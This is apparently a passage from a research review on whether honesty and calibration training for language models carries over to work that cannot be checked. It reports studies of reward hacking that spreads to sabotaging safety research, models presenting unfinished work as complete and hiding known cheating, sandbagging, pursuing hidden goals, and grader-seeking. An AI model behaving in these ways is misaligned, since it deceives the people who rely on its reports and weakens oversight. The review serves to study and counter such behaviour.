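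Another approach gives more weight to attempts whose results surprise the model. In *Prospective Hindsight*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary training treats a failure the same way whether the model expected it or was sure of success. They asked the model to predict each result before the verifier gave its verdict, and doubled the weight of attempts where the prediction was wrong. By the end of training on science questions, 23.9% of the answers the model expected to be right were wrong, compared with 34.2% without the extra weight. On a tool-use task, the share fell from 40.7% to 33.6%, but adding weight to attempts at random also lowered it, to 36.3%. Surprise explains most of the benefit on the science questions and less than half of it on the tool-use task.

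Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, reserves two special tokens and uses their relative probability as the model's confidence, instead of having the model write a number. Developers can then adjust the confidence directly, without waiting for the model to try a better number. CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration in their main tests. The practical benefit is clearest when a user accepts only the half of the maths answers in which the model is most confident and sends the rest for checking. With CREDO, 98.6% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 95.2% for RLCR, 92.7% for plain GRPO and 71.2% for the untrained model.

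## Whether honesty carries over to work that cannot be checked

Using rewards to train a model to admit doubt requires someone to know the right answer, and much important work has no known answer. Developers can train on checkable tasks and hope that the benefits carry over. For example, they might train a model on maths and code, then ask it for a plan to shorten a hospital's waiting times. The model's skill determines whether the plan is any good. Its calibration determines whether its stated confidence in the plan is justified. Its tendency to report truthfully determines whether it mentions that it never opened the staffing data. A model can improve at one of these without improving at the others, so developers need separate evidence that each carries over.

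### Skill carries over in part

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested whether training on checkable problems also improves open-ended conversation. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the reward. For some copies, a verifier rewarded answers that matched a reference answer. For others, a reward model trained on human preferences scored whole replies without seeing a reference answer.

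The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 maths problems each model got right, and its win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. In these two conversation tests, an AI judge compares the model's replies with another model's.

| Training prompts and reward | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Maths, verifier | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
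| Many subjects, verifier | 77.6% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Verified maths training produced 45% of the improvement in conversation that chat training did on AlpacaEval, and 71% on Arena-Hard. General-Reasoner-4B, which had trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions, scored about the same in conversation as the maths-trained model. Across all eight of Yin and colleagues' training runs, MATH-500 scores differed by at most 3.4 points while AlpacaEval scores differed by up to 31, so a developer could not have picked the best model for conversation from the maths scores alone.

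Part of this gap arises because the chat-trained model had practised something close to the tests, since reward models and AI judges both stand in for human preferences. It was still 14 points ahead of the maths-trained model on Arena-Hard after an adjustment for style, so longer or better formatted replies do not explain its lead. But people can prefer a wrong reply, and neither conversation test measures whether a model has become better at finding the truth.

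Skill also carried over from chat to maths. Chat training raised the MATH-500 score almost as much as training on verified maths did, although verified maths training did slightly better on the hardest competition problems. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may capture some aspects of correctness. This fits the argument from information, because the reward model learned from people's judgements and so adds outside knowledge.

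### Calibration tests stop at the answer key

Researchers have tested calibration training on many sets of questions, nearly all with known answers. For example, *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer factual questions from documents or say "I don't know". The reward for an answer is +1 if it is right or −1 if it is wrong, minus half the squared gap between the model's confidence and the result. A wrong answer scores −1.405 if the model was 90% confident and −1.045 if it was 30% confident.

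The reward for "I don't know" depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. It is about +0.44 if one of six attempts is right, because the model probably can't answer reliably, and about −0.44 if five are right. This approach reduced the average calibration error by 30.8% across two models and three sets of questions. But calculating the calibration error and every term in the reward requires knowing which answers are right.

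Good calibration in one field may not hold in another. Suppose a model learns that its tidy, detailed maths solutions are right 90% of the time, and then assigns 90% confidence to equally tidy business arguments. If only half of those arguments are right, the model is badly overconfident, and testing it on maths problems will not reveal this. Wang and colleagues saw a similar problem within maths, where a calibration-trained model's confidence fell far less than its accuracy on harder problems.

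Researchers can extend these tests to forecasts, which can be checked once the outcomes are known. For a claim that nobody can ever settle, such as which of two ethical theories is right, there may be no accuracy rate to compare with the model's confidence.

### Rewarding honest behaviour directly

A disposition might carry over more easily than a skill, since admitting to a skipped step is much the same in medicine as in engineering. The best evidence for this comes from *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), in which OpenAI researchers trained a model on 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness about its own reasoning and willingness to accept correction. They generated difficult conversations in 12 fields, each with criteria for a good response. In one, a user asks whether a medical trial the assistant cited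 earlier is real. The model earns reward under the criteria for plainly retracting the claim and for not inventing another citation.

These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the rest was standard reinforcement-learning data. Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a control model on standard data alone, with the same amount of computation. They compared the two models on evaluations that other teams had designed, covering behaviour such as deception, cheating on code and harmful advice. They also trained a version in which the 5% came only from health conversations.

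| Training and test | Evaluations improved | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 fields, all independent evaluations | 44 of 53 | 9.1 points |
| All 12 fields, evaluations using real user data | 14 of 16 | 3.6 points |
| Health only, evaluations outside health | 17 of 19 | 11.3 points |

The health-only result is the most striking, because the model became less likely to cheat on code after honesty training that involved no code. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks rose substantially, from 0.136 to 0.400, though it still cheated often.

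Several controls support the claim that the reward caused the change. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, compared with seven under the original reward. The model trained with the original reward refused more often than the control on the alignment evaluations (23.9% of responses versus 13.2%), but it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases in which neither model refused.

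The gain was smaller on real user data, which may be because a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Those evaluations also measure different things from the rest, which could explain the difference instead. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that test awareness may contribute. They also acknowledge that evaluations with different subjects and formats may depend on the same underlying tendency to be honest, which they regard as part of their hypothesis. If so, the results are good evidence that this tendency spreads between subjects.

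Honesty evaluations are weaker evidence about work that nobody can check, because the people who design them must decide what counts as deception or cheating and build a way to detect it. A misleading claim that no grader can recognise does not lower a model's score.

### Teaching a model to confess

OpenAI has also tried rewarding honesty separately from the task. After the model answers, OpenAI prompts it to write a confession that states what the answer was supposed to achieve, whether it succeeded, and any doubts. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the task, so a model that cheated loses no reward by admitting it.

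Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that the truth is usually the easier way to earn the reward, without assuming that the judge is hard to fool. Suppose a false denial convinces the judge half the time, while an honest admission, which can point to the exact line where the model cheated, succeeds 90% of the time. The model then earns more on average by confessing. As with the bluffing threshold, honesty earns more only if the model can back it up often enough.

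One experiment used a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The task was to write text in which each sentence had a set number of words. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge became less accurate at spotting failures. The same judge graded the model's confessions, yet the confessions' accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In one confession, the model admitted that it had labelled sentences with the required word counts without meeting them.

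Barak and colleagues also tested confessions on other kinds of misconduct that training had not covered. After training, a model that had misbehaved was generally more likely to say so and to count it as a failure. Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, was an apparent exception. The model often admitted giving wrong answers, but not that it gave them to avoid a stated consequence of scoring well.

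The judge doesn't need reference answers, so developers could use confessions throughout training, including on open-ended tasks. But the argument depends on the judge finding an honest admission more convincing than a false denial. This is likely when a model admits skipping a test, but much less likely when it admits that a risk assessment may rest on a poor analogy. Barak and colleagues also found that models more often fail to confess when they are confused than when they misbehave intentionally. Confessions therefore offer less protection against the honest mistakes that Bowkis and colleagues fear will compound in safety research.

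### From small admissions to hidden goals

A much smaller intervention can also have wide effects. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The assistant answered correctly in half of them and incorrectly in the rest. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the assistant always replied truthfully.

Li and colleagues tested the model on tasks of 20 to 150 turns, with instructions to pursue a hidden goal and keep it secret. In one task, a user wanted help organising a day trip, and the hidden goal was to keep sharing the user's location with an outside email address. When later asked whether it had a hidden goal, the original GPT-4.1 always denied it. The fine-tuned model almost always admitted it, and when it had no hidden goal, it claimed to have one in at most 1% of cases. When questioned further,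 it revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task.

This comes close to the hoped-for transfer, since the training used only facts that anyone could look up, while the test involved long tasks and pressure to lie. But the model could read its hidden goal in its own instructions, whereas an agent that has persuaded itself that its research is sound has no such text to report. The fine-tuned model also pursued the hidden goals as successfully as before, so the training made it more honest under questioning but did not improve its behavior. Li and colleagues also found that removing the opening multiple-choice question and asking more open-ended ones led to more denials.

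All three methods train honesty directly, and none shows that a model becomes honest by learning to solve checkable problems. Jagadeesh and colleagues' control model received plenty of ordinary reinforcement learning and still did worse on most of the honesty tests. The encouraging evidence therefore supports adding honesty training to verified rewards rather than relying on verified rewards alone.

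### When cheating spreads

Bad habits can also carry over. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to exploit coding rewards went on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging safety research and cooperating with malicious users. The most reliable remedy they tested was inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat on coding tasks, but its behaviour elsewhere changes much less.

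*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B. Jose and Stastny trained the model on 103 programming problems whose tests demanded wrong outputs, so it could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time. Jose and Stastny then gave the models unrelated temptations, including one in which a trading assistant could gain influence by fabricating a colleague's breach of the rules. The models that had learned to cheat behaved worse than those that had not, while models trained with inoculation prompts scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

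When Jose and Stastny patched the exploits before training, the problem did not arise. Fixing a verifier can therefore help prevent bad behavior on tasks that the verifier does not check.

Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent cheating from spreading to other misbehaviour by first training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model seemed to accept this view, defending it in debates and approving of its own cheating. Yet after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents. It scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Anyone relying on the model's stated beliefs would have predicted the opposite. Jose and Stastny think the documents may have strengthened the model's existing link between cheating and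 bad behaviour.

Some models have learned a wide range of coding exploits without becoming much worse outside coding, so the spread is not inevitable. Golechha and colleagues, whom Jose and Stastny cite, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies models that can edit both a program and its tests, treats the spread of reward hacking beyond code as an open question. Whether it spreads seems to depend on the model, the exploits, and what the model already associates with cheating.

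### Overselling where checks are weak

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research described a less dramatic kind of dishonesty, based mostly on work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often stopped early, played down problems and presented unfinished work as complete. This happened mainly on large or difficult tasks that a program could not easily check, and much less on ordinary software work.

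In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks concurrently. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

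Greenblatt often saw models that did not volunteer a problem but admitted it as soon as someone asked. Confession training and Li and colleagues' fine-tuning both work by asking, so they are only a partial solution. The person has to know there is something to ask about, or routinely ask about everything.

Errors can compound when a model doesn't report a problem it knows about. Greenblatt had several agents work on the same problem separately, then asked another to combine their methods. One of the methods was blatant cheating. The combining agent knew this but did not clearly say so until asked, and by then Greenblatt had wasted effort tuning the result. Separate AI reviewers helped, but misleading reports sometimes persuaded them too.

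Greenblatt attributes this to reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks, where graders reward apparent success. If a grader notices a visible failure but not a missing section, a model gets more reward by skipping the part it might get wrong without saying so. This is a guess, since Greenblatt did not have access to the training process. It is consistent with Mahmoud and colleagues' models learning to exploit weak judges, but a model that fails to notice its mistakes would produce some of the same behaviour. Greenblatt also pushes models harder than most users do, which probably makes these problems more common.

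Greenblatt gave these particular problems about a 70% chance of being greatly reduced within a year and about a 45% chance of almost disappearing. But Greenblatt thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and programs cannot help. Evidence from newer models is mixed. Kirgis and colleagues' agents showed no sign of misrepresenting their data, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not report its reruns in Owen and Bye's test.

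### Honest because the grader wants it

A model might tell the truth only because it believes a grader rewards the truth. On checked tasks, it would look the same as a model that is honest for its own sake. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, presents a way to tell the two apart.

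They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. In a simple case, one copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style while OpenAI's leadership prefers the alternative. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy does.

If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero.

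Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on, while similar gaps between other authorities stayed small. They then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the task. In another, it faced a penalty unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The model's honesty depended little on what it believed the grader wanted at first, but depended heavily on that belief by a late stage of training.

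To check the method, they applied it to models with a known disposition. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit rewards had a gap of 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the original model. This supports the measure, though Jose and Stastny's results show that training on invented documents can have unexpected effects.

These findings do not show how a released model behaves, because the o3 checkpoints had no safety training and newer models have replaced o3. But recent models show signs of related behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. However, a model can think about how it will be judged and still do what the user asked.

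The results of honesty training are harder to interpret if the model may be seeking reward. Such a model would learn to confess when a judge rewards confession, and would do well on any evaluation it recognised as a test of honesty. It is much less clear how it would behave on work it expected nobody to grade.

### Hidden answers make transfer hard to measure

Easy-to-hard generalisation aims to get truthful answers to hard questions by training a model on tasks people can check, in the hope that the behaviour holds on tasks they cannot. Unsupervised elicitation has the same aim but uses no correct answers, looking instead for signs of truth in the model's own judgements or internal activity. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They chose questions with known answers, hid those answers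 from the methods, and used them only to mark the results.

Earlier tests had often been unrealistically easy, so Canavan and colleagues built three harder ones:

- Something stands out more than the truth. In one set of maths problems, a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. In another, political statements were true or false but also leaned left or right.
- The examples are lopsided. The task was to detect malicious computer commands, but 99% or even all of the training examples were safe.
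- Some questions have no definite answer. Maths solutions appeared alongside political opinions, and a good method would be confident about the maths but not about the opinions.

No method reliably did well on any of the three. The reason is clearest in contrast-consistent search, which looks for a pattern in the model's activity that gives opposite values to a statement and its denial. Truth fits this description, but so does whether a particular character would agree with the statement. On the political statements, most methods detected political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. Combining easy-to-hard and unsupervised methods, or pooling several predictors, sometimes helped but did not solve the problem.

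Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that had not been trained as assistants, and did not let them reason before answering. Their main easy-to-hard method also learned from a very simple task, judging which of two numbers is larger. Stronger models and broader training might do better. But developers would have the same difficulty telling whether they did, because Canavan and colleagues could recognise these failures only by looking at the hidden answers. On a question nobody can answer, a method that had learned to predict popular opinion could look as successful as one that had learned to find the truth.

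### A more decisive test

A better test of transfer would train a model on tasks whose answers are available, then evaluate it on tasks whose answers arrive later. Two copies of the same model would train on the same maths, code and factual questions, with the same amount of computation. One copy would be rewarded only for being correct, while the other would also be rewarded for accurate confidence and honest reports. Jagadeesh and colleagues' control model and health-only training already provide much of this design.

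Both copies would then work on questions whose answers nobody involved yet knows, such as how future events will turn out or what laboratory experiments still in progress will find. The evaluators would lock away the models' answers, stated confidence and reports until the results came in. Those results would show whether skill and calibration had carried over.

Measuring honesty requires a different comparison, because an honest model can be wrong. The evaluators could compare each report with a complete log of what the agent did. If the report describes five successful checks but the log records three successes and two failures, the report is misleading even if the final answer is correct. They could also ask the agent about problems after it submits its report. A problem that it admits only when asked would count as the kind of silence that Greenblatt describes.

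The evaluators could test whether honesty depends on the grader by repeating the test and using Højmark and colleagues' method to change what each copy of the model believes about how graders will judge its work. If honesty falls when the model believes that graders reward only apparent success, then part of what carried over was a habit of pleasing graders.

If the control omitted a known problem from 40% of its reports and the honesty-trained copy did so in 30%, such a test would need about 350 tasks per copy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. It would also need several training runs of each kind, since Jose and Stastny's scores varied considerably between runs of the same experiment.

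No experiment so far has combined all of these parts. Even a clearly successful one would not cover questions that are never answered, or are answered too late to prevent harm. For these, evaluators could still compare an agent's report with its log, which would reveal a skipped step or a hidden failure but not a mistaken judgement that the agent sincerely held.
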